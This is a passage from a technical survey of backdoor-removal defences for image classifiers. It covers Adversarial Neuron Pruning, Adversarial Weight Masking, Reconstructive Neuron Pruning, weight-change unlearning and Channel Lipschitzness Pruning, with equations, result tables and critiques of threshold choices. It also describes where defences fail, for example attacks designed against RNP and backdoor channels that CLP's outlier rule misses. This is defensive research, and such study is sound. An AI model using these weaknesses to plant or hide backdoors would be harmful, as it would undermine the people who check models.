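| 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 239 | 1.30% |
| 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 281 | 5.30% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 296 | 31.34% |

Extra steps help at the small budget but do harm at the large one. There, ten steps removed 63 more neurons than one step did and left much more of the backdoor, while the running time rose from about 240 to 950 seconds. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a strong perturbation makes many neurons sensitive, including ones unrelated to the backdoor, and the algorithm can no longer separate these from the backdoor neurons.

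If that's right, the min-max objective only roughly matches what the defender wants, and at $\epsilon = 0.4$ ANP works because it solves the inner problem badly. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, a later defence that also learns masks, exposes the relevant neurons by making the network unlearn its ordinary task rather than by perturbing neurons.

The results are hard to reconcile with Wu and Wang's claim that ANP "is not sensitive to hyper-parameters". They base this on tests where ANP did well for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.6 and $\epsilon$ between 0.2 and 0.7. The claim looks sound for $\alpha$ on the networks they tried, because the curves for BadNets, Blend and the clean-label checkerboards have similar shapes, with low attack success until $\alpha$ passes 0.5. The range for $\epsilon$ comes from BadNets on ResNet-18. A budget of 0.4 is well within that range, but with ten steps it left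 attack success at 31.34% on Blend. It also failed on MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, where the optimisation didn't converge until they halved the budget to 0.2.

A defender who made the wrong choice would have trouble noticing it from clean accuracy. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the ten-step network was the one with the working backdoor, but it also had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 94.28%, compared with 93.44% for the single-step network. Wu and Wang suggest that the defender plant a known backdoor in a network of her own and tune the settings on that. This seems sensible, though it assumes that the settings carry over to the attack and the network she actually has.

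The mask threshold raises the same problem. Wu and Wang tested four network designs and found that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all of them. Pruning a fixed fraction of neurons did not work for all four, because ResNet-18 had to lose about 5% of its neurons before the attack failed, while MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy beyond 5%. Later work suggests that the choice of threshold matters more than these results imply. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that BackdoorBench picks ANP's threshold by looking at attack success on the test set, which no real defender can do. On a network with no working backdoor, ANP's loss of clean accuracy rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points under a rule that doesn't use test-set attack success.

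### Adversarial Weight Masking

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that ANP does badly when the defender has very few images or when the network is small. With ten images from CIFAR-10, the perturbed network no longer favoured the target class, so the perturbation gave little indication of which neurons to remove. The small network was a version of VGG, an older image network, with six convolutional layers and only 32 channels in each of the first two. Removing one of those channels discards a lot of information that the ordinary task needs.

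Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) gives a mask to each weight instead of each neuron, and it never rounds the masks to 0 or 1. In place of perturbed neurons, it uses a perturbed picture. The full objective is

$$\min_{\mathbf{m}\in[0,1]^d}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{m}\odot\boldsymbol{\theta}),y\big) + \beta\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\Delta}\|_1\le\tau}\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\Delta};\mathbf{m}\odot\boldsymbol{\theta}),y\big)\right] + \gamma\|\mathbf{m}\|_1$$

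where $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ contains the network's $d$ weights, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own mask, and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is a single pattern added to all the images. The limit $\tau$ keeps the pattern's total size down. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weigh the loss on clean images against the loss on images with the pattern, and $\gamma$ puts a small price on the sum of the masks, which pushes more of them towards zero. Each round starts with an empty pattern, takes several steps to make it as harmful as possible, and then takes several steps to adjust the masks against it.

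The pattern serves the same purpose as the reconstructed trigger in Neural Cleanse, but AWM doesn't search label by label. It accepts any pattern that causes mistakes on many images at once. The pattern may differ from the attacker's trigger, but Chai and Chen treat it as a reasonable substitute because the defender doesn't know the target class.

AWM can shrink an outlier weight without removing it, so a mask of 0.1 turns a weight of 4.0 into 0.4. But its objective doesn't specifically penalize large weights. In the term $\gamma\|\mathbf{m}\|_1$, a mask of 1 adds the same penalty whether the weight is 4.0 or 0.01. AWM shrinks a weight if the recovered pattern depends on it and classifying clean images doesn't.

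The most striking results come from tests with one image per class, ten in total, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Chai and Chen expect a network with no backdoor to have an attack success rate of about 10%, and they consider a backdoor removed if the rate falls below 15%. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those of Wu and Wang, who exclude images of the target class.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | After ANP | After AWM | Attack success after ANP | After AWM |
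|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.83% | 60.35% | 76.46% | 32.83% | 8.98% |
| Trojan, square | 88.27% | 68.32% | 78.26% | 13.88% | 10.68% |
| Trojan, watermark | 88.00% | 50.42% | 74.28% | 35.50% | 8.66% |
| Invisible trigger, $l_0$ | 88.23% | 63.42% | 69.94% | 22.46% | 10.18% |
| Invisible trigger, $l_2$ | 88.51% | 67.08% | 76.60% | 76.16% | 10.64% |

AWM removed all five backdoors by this standard, and ANP removed one. Chai and Chen call the loss of accuracy minimal, which understates a drop of 10 to 18 points. With 500 images, the drop was 2 to 5 points. AWM still removed all five backdoors, while ANP left more than 30% attack success on two of them.

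On the small VGG, ANP cut accuracy from about 86% to between 58% and 77%, even with 5,000 images, while AWM kept it between 82% and 84%. AWM failed on the same network against the $l_0$ invisible trigger, leaving attack success at 20.54% with 500 images and 45.36% with 50.

Chai and Chen added the parts of AWM one at a time. For BadNets with ten images, ANP left 34.38% attack success and 53.26% clean accuracy in this test. Soft masks on the weights lowered attack success to 10.16% and raised accuracy to 73.34%. Perturbing the input image instead of the neurons raised accuracy to 80.38% and left attack success about the same. Adding the penalty on the masks then lowered accuracy to 76.46%. Results for the other attacks are less consistent, but with ten images the soft masks generally account for most of the fall in attack success, and perturbing the input image accounts for much of the gain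 in accuracy.

AWM has a mask for every weight, yet it coped better than ANP with ten images. This counts slightly against Wu and Wang's argument that ANP can manage with few images because it has few masks. The number of masks clearly isn't all that matters. Perhaps soft masks make overfitting less damaging, since a mistaken mask weakens one connection instead of deleting a channel.

With one image per class on German traffic signs (43 images), AWM reduced attack success on ResNet-18 to between 0.3% and 7.1% for the five single-target attacks. ANP did about as well on some of them but left attack success at 46.52% for the Trojan watermark. ANP kept slightly more clean accuracy in four of the five cases, so AWM's accuracy advantage on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to this dataset.

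Chai and Chen also masked one layer of the small VGG at a time, using 100 images. The attack success rate was 3.34% after masking only the first convolutional layer and 60.19% after masking only the sixth. This agrees with what Wu and Wang saw on handwritten digits and is another reason to doubt that the last convolutional layer is the best place to prune.

Other researchers haven't reproduced AWM's lead over ANP. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) tested both defences against eight attacks, using four network designs and three datasets. With ten images per class, the median attack success rate was 74.7% after AWM and 25.2% after ANP.

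## Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: unlearn, then recover

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) finds backdoor neurons by changing each neuron a little in the most damaging direction. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) damages the backdoored network much more, training it to get clean images wrong until it does no better than random guessing. The method then recovers the network's accuracy by turning filters down, and prunes the filters turned down the most. As with ANP, the defender needs a few clean images but no trigger, and doesn't fine-tune afterwards.

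### Two objectives on the same images

The unlearning step reverses ordinary training, by looking for weights that make the loss on the defence data large:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_d}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network $f$, $\mathcal{D}_d$ is the defence data, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. Li and colleagues call this neuron-level unlearning, but it can change every weight separately. The loss has no upper limit, so they stop early instead of looking for the maximum.

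The recovery step freezes the unlearned weights $\hat\theta$ and trains only a list of masks $\mathbf{m}$, one for each of the $n$ filters:

$$\min_{\mathbf{m}\in[0,1]^n}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_d}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\,\mathbf{m}\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies all the weights in a filter by that filter's mask. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure is as follows.

1. Take 500 clean images and update all the weights in the direction that raises the loss.
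2. Stop when accuracy on those images falls to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. This takes between 5 and 15 passes through the images.
3. Record the label that the unlearned network now favours, which is probably the attacker's target.
4. Set every mask to 1 and train the masks on the same images for 20 passes, clipping them to [0, 1].
5. Return to the original network and remove the filters whose masks are below a threshold. Choose the threshold that removes as many filters as possible for an acceptable loss of clean accuracy, about 2 points.

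The unlearned network serves only to rank the filters. Filters that survive keep their original weights, including any outliers.

### Why the unlearned network predicts the attacker's class

The loss on a picture of a ship grows when some other label gets a high score. A backdoored network already has neurons that can push any picture towards one particular label, so strengthening them is an easy way to raise the loss. Min, Pham and Sun (2024) give roughly this explanation in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*. Li and colleagues instead propose that unlearning erases the clean features but leaves the backdoor mostly intact, so the network tends to predict the attacker's class. If Li and colleagues are right, backdoor neurons should change little during unlearning, whereas Min and colleagues' explanation implies that they change a lot.

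Wu and Wang had already seen that perturbed networks tend to predict the attacker's class, and unlearning resembles a very large perturbation. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Expose Before You Defend*. They scored each method by how far it lowered clean accuracy while keeping attack success high, with a maximum of 1. Across ten attacks, unlearning averaged 0.92 and worst-case weight perturbation averaged 0.88, though perturbation scored higher on four. Fine-tuning on random wrong labels averaged 0.76.

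In the 2023 experiments, the label favoured by the unlearned network was the target class in every trial for all ten attacks tested. Neural Cleanse identified the target in 0% to 95% of trials, depending on the attack. However, all the attacks targeted class 0, so a method that always answered "class 0" would also have scored 100%. A clean network might also favour one label when unlearning reduces its accuracy to chance. The favoured label is therefore a good guess at the target if the network has a backdoor, but weak evidence that it has one.

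### Why recovery trains masks instead of weights

If the recovery step could change every weight, it could undo the unlearning and reveal nothing about the backdoor. Masks prevent this because there are far fewer of them than weights. Li and colleagues argue that the network then has to reuse its dormant backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, and that this lowers those neurons' mask values.

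It's hard to see how that would work, since a mask between 0 and 1 can weaken a filter but can't make it detect anything new. A simpler explanation is that the unlearned network labels almost everything "plane", and the quickest way for a mask to correct this is to weaken the filters that push towards "plane". Suppose a picture of a ship scores 1 for "ship" and 4 for "plane", with 3.5 of the 4 coming from one backdoor filter. A mask of 0.1 on that filter lowers the "plane" score to 0.85, and "ship" wins. Training that could change any weight might instead raise the "ship" score to 5 and leave the backdoor filter unchanged.

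The asymmetry seems to matter in practice. On a BadNets network, Li and colleagues tried unlearning either weights or filters, then recovering either weights or filters. Only unlearning weights and then recovering filters removed the backdoor. They also left out or replaced each step, with the following results on BadNets.

| Procedure | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.40% | 100% |
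| Unlearn, then prune without recovery | 40.5% | 0% |
| Recover without unlearning | 93.39% | 100% |
| Train on wrong labels instead of unlearning | 80.58% | 3.64% |
| Full method | 92.22% | 0.20% |

Training on wrong labels did much worse against the input-aware attack and left attack success at 76.06%.

### Results on twelve attacks

The main experiments use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images. Most of the twelve attacks poison 8% to 10% of the training data, and several are harder than those Wu and Wang used. WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. Feature collision optimises the poisoned images so that the network represents them internally much as it does clean ones. LIRA learns a trigger that people can't easily see, and Adaptive Blend is a version of Blend designed to evade defences. The bottom row covers five attacks on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, using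 ResNet-34 and 500 clean images.

| Attack | Attack success before | After ANP | After RNP | Clean accuracy before | After ANP | After RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.53% | 0.20% | 93.40% | 91.61% | 92.22% |
| Blend | 100% | 0.50% | 0.33% | 93.10% | 92.31% | 92.62% |
| Input-aware | 99.97% | 9.20% | 15.24% | 91.36% | 89.66% | 90.18% |
| WaNet | 99.10% | 13.14% | 10.98% | 93.67% | 92.64% | 92.83% |
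| Feature collision | 100% | 74.75% | 1.80% | 94.67% | 81.97% | 90.93% |
| LIRA | 100% | 20.25% | 13.51% | 92.71% | 87.78% | 92.26% |
| Adaptive Blend | 71.86% | 23.71% | 1.09% | 92.16% | 90.16% | 90.38% |
| Average of all twelve | 96.34% | 14.25% | 5.03% | 93.54% | 90.64% | 92.18% |
| Average, ImageNet subset | 93.89% | 18.43% | 8.87% | 88.98% | 72.91% | 85.91% |

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) had lower attack success than ANP on nine of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks and higher clean accuracy on all twelve. It also pruned fewer neurons every time, for example 41 instead of 94 on BadNets. Much of the gap in average attack success comes from the feature collision attack. Without it, the averages are 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for RNP.

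ANP may also have been at a disadvantage. Wu and Wang reported 0.88% attack success for ANP against the single-target input-aware attack, while Li and colleagues reported 9.20% with the same network design and number of images. The two groups may have set up the attack differently, or Li and colleagues may have used settings that didn't suit ANP.

The paper also describes an attack designed against RNP. The attacker finds the neurons that RNP would prune, perturbs them adversarially, and fine-tunes the network on clean data. The resulting backdoor was weaker even before any defence was applied, with an attack success rate of 73.36%. RNP reduced this rate to 18.09%, while ANP reduced it to 54.01%.

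### Sensitivity to the settings

The pruning threshold matters a great deal. These are the results for the BadNets network.

| Mask threshold | Neurons removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.50% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Li and colleagues write that thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 consistently gave the best results, but on this network 0.5 left the backdoor untouched. A defender choosing from the thresholds in the table would succeed with 0.7 if she accepted a loss of up to 2 points of clean accuracy, but if she accepted only 1 point she would choose 0.65 and keep a backdoor that works 81% of the time. As with Fine-Pruning, she couldn't tell from clean accuracy that the backdoor remained. Removing a fixed 1% of the neurons also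 worked on this network, with 0.47% attack success.

Using 5,000 defence images instead of 500 generally lowered attack success, but in the worst cases it also cut clean accuracy from nearly 90% to below 30%. Li and colleagues suspect that triggers covering the whole picture resemble clean features, so more unlearning leads the method to prune clean neurons. The number of updates may also matter, because a pass through 5,000 images has ten times as many as a pass through 500 and could easily overshoot the stopping point. This would fit the finding that going from 10 to 15 unlearning passes substantially lowered clean accuracy for four of five attacks without reducing attack success.

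The results also depend on which layers are masked. On BadNets, masking only the first of ResNet-18's four blocks of layers left 9.98% attack success and 73.37% clean accuracy, while masking only the last block gave 6.50% and 93.61%. Wu and Wang, and later Chai and Chen, got better results from early layers in small networks, so the best place to prune seems to depend on the network and the method.

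RNP worked about as well on VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2 as on ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0, a lightweight design, it lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 12 points, although ANP lowered it far more.

### Measuring how far the weights move

RNP uses the masks to find the backdoor and ignores how the weights changed during unlearning. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, use the changes themselves. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, they add up the absolute change in each of its weights:

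$$\mathrm{NWC}_k^{(l)}=\sum_i\left|\hat\theta_{k,i}^{(l)}-\theta_{k,i}^{(l)}\right|$$

NWC stands for neuron weight change, $\theta$ is the original weight, and $\hat\theta$ is the weight after unlearning. NWC depends on how much unlearning changes each weight, regardless of the weight's size. A weight of 4.0 that unlearning leaves unchanged adds nothing, while one that moves from 0.1 to 0.6 adds 0.5.

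The paper compares unlearning on clean images with unlearning on triggered images. A defender normally can't do the second, but it shows directly which neurons the backdoor depends on. For four attacks (BadNets, the input-aware attack, WaNet, and one with a different invisible trigger for each image), the paper plots the weight changes of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet-18. Neurons that changed a lot under clean unlearning also tended to change a lot under backdoor unlearning.

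The activations suggest why. Before unlearning, the highest average activation was 1.71 in the backdoored network and 0.57 in a clean one. Clean unlearning raised the activations on triggered images, and backdoor unlearning lowered them. Both changed activations on clean images only slightly. The two kinds of unlearning therefore shift the same neurons in opposite directions, but the formula takes absolute values, which removes the difference in sign.

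This supports Min and colleagues' explanation over the one in the RNP paper. Li and colleagues assumed that unlearning mainly changes clean neurons, so when they tested pruning without recovery, they removed the neurons that changed least. If backdoor neurons change most, they probably removed the wrong neurons, which may partly explain why clean accuracy fell to 40.5%. RNP can still work if the assumption is wrong, because it uses the masks to choose which neurons to prune.

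Lin and colleagues, who had the triggers, also ranked neurons by how much the trigger changes their activation. Whatever share of neurons they selected, those with the largest weight changes overlapped more with the top of this ranking than those chosen by Fine-Pruning, ANP or RNP.

### Resetting weights and fine-tuning

Their defence has two stages and uses 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

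1. Unlearn the clean images until accuracy falls to 10%, and compute every neuron's weight change.
2. Go back to the original network and select the 15% of neurons that changed most.
3. Pool the weights of these neurons and set the 70% that changed most to zero.
4. Fine-tune the whole network for 20 passes, with a penalty on the size of the gradient.

The loss in the fine-tuning stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big\|_2$$

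where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lin and colleagues added it because neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients than those in clean ones. It doesn't penalise large weights. Unlike pruned weights, the zeroed ones can also grow back during fine-tuning.

On BadNets, the reset alone brought attack success to 0% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.32% to 80.94%. Results on three other attacks were similar, with clean accuracy falling by about 10 points. Resetting all the weights in the selected neurons lowered clean accuracy further, to 69.53% on BadNets by the time the attack had failed. So the neurons selected by unlearning also matter for clean images, and the two-stage method depends on fine-tuning to recover the lost accuracy.

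Fine-tuning then restored a little of the backdoor. On the Blend attack, ordinary fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 82.72% to 91.40%, but it also raised attack success from 0% to 6.39%. Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty gave 91.61% clean accuracy and 2.61% attack success.

The fine-tuning learning rate must be chosen carefully. The default of 0.01 gave an average attack success rate of 2.18% over eight attacks and 91.70% clean accuracy. A rate of 0.001 raised clean accuracy to 92.50% but left an average attack success rate of 7.12%, with 15.19% on Blend. A defender choosing between them by clean accuracy would therefore pick 0.001, the less effective defence. The shares of neurons and weights to reset matter less, since results stayed good over a wide range of both.

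Min and colleagues apply the same signal to the final layer only, where each neuron gives the score for one class. When a neuron changes by an unusually large amount, they reset its weights to random values, then fine-tune with a penalty that pushes these weights away from their old direction. On a Blend network whose target was class 0, the method flagged the neuron for class 0 and, presumably as a false alarm, the one for class 6. The class 0 neuron changed about twice as much as the class 6 neuron, which fits the unlearned network's preference for the attacker's class.

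### What the unlearning signal costs

The table compares RNP with ANP in three sets of experiments. Each cell gives the average change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, and then the remaining attack success rate.

| Experiment | ANP | RNP | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | −2.90, 14.25% | −1.36, 5.03% | – |
| Min and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | −4.87, 13.96% | −9.61, 6.60% | – |
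| Lin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | −0.32, 36.53% | −2.35, 29.28% | +0.36, 2.18% |
| Lin and colleagues, traffic signs | +0.04, 40.03% | −0.09, 56.97% | −0.47, 0.93% |
| Lin and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | −3.30, 40.21% | −23.98, 0.02% | −2.39, 1.01% |

Using the original RNP code and 1% clean data, Min and colleagues got an attack success rate similar to the original paper's, but lost about seven times as much clean accuracy. On Blend, RNP removed the backdoor completely, but clean accuracy fell by 23 points. Lin and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on traffic signs, but the attacks still worked more than half the time. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, RNP removed nearly every backdoor but ruined the network. RNP seems to prune too much in some cases and too little in others, as expected from a method so sensitive to its threshold. It may still rank neurons well even where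 the final result is poor.

Other evidence suggests that the ranking is useful. In the original RNP experiments, Li and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning left the Blend attack with a 68.22% success rate when applied to the backdoored network, but 0% when applied to the unlearned one. Lin and colleagues also improved Fine-Pruning against most attacks by ranking neurons according to weight change instead of activation.

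The two-stage method's advantage over RNP comes partly from fine-tuning and having more data, not entirely from a better signal. Lin and colleagues gave RNP only 0.5% of the training data because it had failed with 5%. With 0.5%, their own method averaged 86.42% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, below RNP's 88.99%, but it was far better at removing backdoors, with an average attack success of 2.93%.

RNP and the two-stage method are both quick. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, RNP took 123 seconds, the two-stage method 159 and ANP 505, including loading and testing. On Tiny ImageNet, they took 285, 269 and 2,578 seconds respectively. Unlearning took about 20 seconds on either dataset.

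Both methods perform worse when the attacker poisons fewer images. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 instead of 5,000, RNP left 5.29% attack success on BadNets and lowered clean accuracy to 84.8%. With 250, it removed the backdoor but left only 56.32% clean accuracy, which fine-tuning raised to 77.29%. The two-stage method also did worse at a 1% poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues suggest that a weaker attack makes the weight changes of backdoor neurons less distinctive, which would make these neurons harder to identify from weight changes, however a method used them.

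## Channel Lipschitzness pruning: finding outlier neurons without data

Every defence described so far runs clean images through the network. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) instead rank channels using only the numbers stored in the network. A small trigger can change a backdoored network's answer, so they expect some of its channels to respond strongly to small changes in the image. Their method, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), estimates how strongly each channel could respond and removes those whose estimates are unusually high for their layer.

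### A bound on how fast a channel can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|g(\mathbf{x})-g(\mathbf{x}')\|_2\;\le\; L\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs, where the double bars mean length (the square root of the sum of squares). Zheng and colleagues apply this to the function that takes in a picture and puts out a single channel, and call the result the channel Lipschitz constant. If it is 3, altering a picture by a distance of 1 can't change the channel's output by more than 3.

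The exact constant is hard to compute for a deep network, but an upper bound is easy. Multiplying by a layer's weight matrix $\mathbf{W}^{(i)}$ can lengthen the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $\|\mathbf{W}^{(i)}\|_2$, the spectral norm of the matrix. A ReLU can't lengthen it at all, and the biases cancel out. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, with weights $\mathbf{w}_k^{(l)}$, this gives

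$$\mathrm{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big)\;\le\;\big\|\mathbf{w}_k^{(l)}\big\|_2\;\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\big\|\mathbf{W}^{(i)}\big\|_2$$

The product covers the earlier layers, so it is the same for every channel in layer $l$. CLP only compares channels within a layer, so it can ignore the product. The formula leaves out the connections that skip layers in a ResNet, but channels in the same layer still share the same input, so the comparison remains fair.

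The remaining factor needs two adjustments in an image network. A convolutional filter acts at every position in the picture, and its exact spectral norm takes a lot of time and memory to compute. Zheng and colleagues approximate it by rearranging the filter into a matrix $\mathbf{W}_k^{(l)}$, with a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the filter, and taking the norm of that. They also treat the convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one layer. In a finished network, batch normalisation multiplies the channel by a fixed number, which depends on the learned scale $\gamma_k$ and the variance $v_k$ stored during training. The channel's score is then

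$$c_k^{(l)}=\frac{|\gamma_k|}{\sqrt{v_k+\varepsilon}}\;\big\|\mathbf{W}_k^{(l)}\big\|_2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

A high Lipschitz bound means that some alteration to the input might change the channel a lot, but the attacker's trigger may not be that alteration. To test whether the bound is related to the trigger's effect, Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor and measured how much the trigger changed each channel on average. Channels with higher bounds tended to change more, and most of the channels that changed by extreme amounts also had abnormally high bounds. This directly supports the relationship, but the test covers only one attack.

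### The pruning rule

CLP does the following in each layer.

1. Compute the score of every channel.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$ of these scores.
3. Remove every channel whose score is above $\mu + u\,s$.

The only setting is $u$, which was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. CLP doesn't fine-tune the network afterwards.

In an invented example, a layer has 16 channels and $u=3$. Five channels score 0.8, five score 1.0, five score 1.2, and a backdoor channel scores 3.0. In a second version, another backdoor channel that scores 3.0 replaces one of the channels that scored 1.0. A third version has no backdoor, and a useful channel that scores 2.0 replaces the original backdoor channel.

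| Invented layer | Mean | Standard deviation | Limit | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One backdoor channel at 3.0 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 2.65 | The backdoor channel |
| Two backdoor channels at 3.0 | 1.25 | 0.68 | 3.29 | None |
| No backdoor, useful channel at 2.0 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 1.93 | The useful channel |

The second backdoor channel raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which puts the limit above both backdoor channels' scores. In general, if a tenth or more of a layer's channels share the same high score, the rule with $u=3$ can't remove any of them. It also can't remove anything from a layer with ten channels or fewer, because no score in such a layer can be more than three standard deviations above the mean.

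An outlier weight doesn't necessarily make its channel an outlier. The invented neuron used earlier to compare the six operations had weights of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 4.0, which give a length of about 4.02. If batch normalisation multiplies them by 0.25, the channel's score is only 1.0. Limits on individual weights would miss the variant that replaces the 4.0 with twenty weights of 0.2. CLP could miss it too, because its weights have a length of only 0.97.

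CLP and a training penalty on outlier weights both target values that are unusual for their layer. But the penalty acts on individual weights during training, whereas CLP scores whole channels after training and removes the outliers, including any weights in them that the ordinary task needs.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on each dataset, using ResNet-18 and poisoning 10% of the training data. They gave the other defences 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The table gives averages over the seven attacks.

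| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet | Attack success, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03% | 98.72% | 63.43% | 97.47% |
| Fine-Pruning | 90.82% | 39.29% | 58.95% | 47.21% |
| ANP | 92.54% | 18.23% | 60.91% | 17.62% |
| CLP | 93.36% | 2.81% | 62.39% | 1.89% |

The input-aware attack was the hardest for CLP on both datasets, with 9.88% and 8.70% attack success remaining. The gap between CLP and ANP on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from a version of BadNets that makes the network label each class as the next one. ANP left 86.22% attack success against it. Without that attack, the averages are 3.1% for CLP and 6.9% for ANP. The figures for the other defences may also contain mistakes, because the paper gives ANP exactly the same clean accuracy and attack success on three CIFAR-10 attacks as a quite different method based on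 fine-tuning. Someone probably copied a few results into the wrong column.

CLP took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. The other defences took between 12 and 26 seconds on a graphics card.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% for five attacks on CIFAR-10, keeping $u=3$. The highest attack success rate was 10.04%, for the clean-label attack. The poisoning rate for that result is given as 1% in the text but 10% in the table. The text is probably right, since nearly all the results labelled 1% in the table match the main experiment, which used 10%.

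Later tests included attacks that CLP fails to stop. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, ran CLP against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found an average attack success rate of 21.41%. Seven averaged about 4%, in line with the original results. The other three succeeded far more often, with rates of 65.87% for feature collision, 60.56% for LIRA, and 58.82% for DFST, which manipulates training to plant the backdoor in the network's internal features. Clean accuracy also fell by 8 to 13 points on these three networks, so CLP was removing channels that mattered for ordinary images while leaving the backdoor in place. Li, Jiang and Yi suggest that the backdoor filters of DFST and LIRA have smaller weights than those of simpler attacks. If so, they wouldn't stand out in CLP's scores.

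### Choosing the threshold

Lowering $u$ removes more channels. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, attack success dropped to near zero while clean accuracy was still high, and accuracy fell only at lower values of $u$. For the Blend attack, any value from 3 to 5 worked about equally well. The clean-label attack had the narrowest range of effective values, perhaps because its backdoor channels have lower scores. At $u=0$, the rule removes every channel whose score is above its layer's mean, and some of the damaged networks gave the target label to every triggered picture.

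The best value of $u$ also depends on the network. It was about 9 for VGG-16, a value that didn't work for the other designs, but values between 3 and 4 did reasonably well on all six designs tested. Zheng and colleagues call CLP robust to the choice of $u$, which seems fair within CIFAR-10.

However, a defender with no data can't tune $u$, because she can't measure clean accuracy. She has to use a value that worked for somebody else, and that value doesn't always carry over, since $u$ was 3 on CIFAR-10 but 5 on Tiny ImageNet. With a few clean images, she could lower $u$ until accuracy started to drop. That drop would be a better guide here than it is for RNP, provided that attack success falls first, as it did in these experiments.

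### What a defender gains and risks without data

The main advantage of CLP is that someone who has downloaded a network but has no images can still use it. *Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later defence that also works without data, describes the need for clean training data as an obstacle for most existing methods. CLP also avoids the risk that someone has slipped triggered images into the defence data, and it is fast enough that a repository could apply it to every network it hosts.

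CLP may damage a network that has no backdoor, because it doesn't check for one. It removes any channel that exceeds the limit, and the limit depends on the other channels in the layer. The invented layer with the useful channel at 2.0 illustrates this risk. If scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of channels would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean by chance, which is six or seven of the 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18. Real scores could easily include more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

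Zheng and colleagues tested only backdoored networks, so it is uncertain how much accuracy a clean one would lose. Their backdoored CIFAR-10 networks lost an average of 0.67 points, which suggests that the loss would often be small. But the useful channels with high scores may be ones a network relies on heavily, and a defender without data could not detect the damage.

### Other signs of an outlier neuron

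Several methods replace the Lipschitz bound with a different measurement. Like CLP, they score whole neurons and remove them after training, but they all need some data.

| Method | What it measures for each neuron | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| CLP | Bound on how fast the output can change | None |
| Peak-activation pruning | Largest activation when a trigger is present | Test images and a reconstructed trigger |
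| Entropy-based pruning | How far the values before the ReLU depart from a bell curve | The poisoned training set |
| Batch-norm statistics pruning | Mismatch between stored statistics and clean images | 10 to 500 clean images |
| Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning | Size of the weights, given their importance for clean images | About 500 clean images |

#### Peak activation

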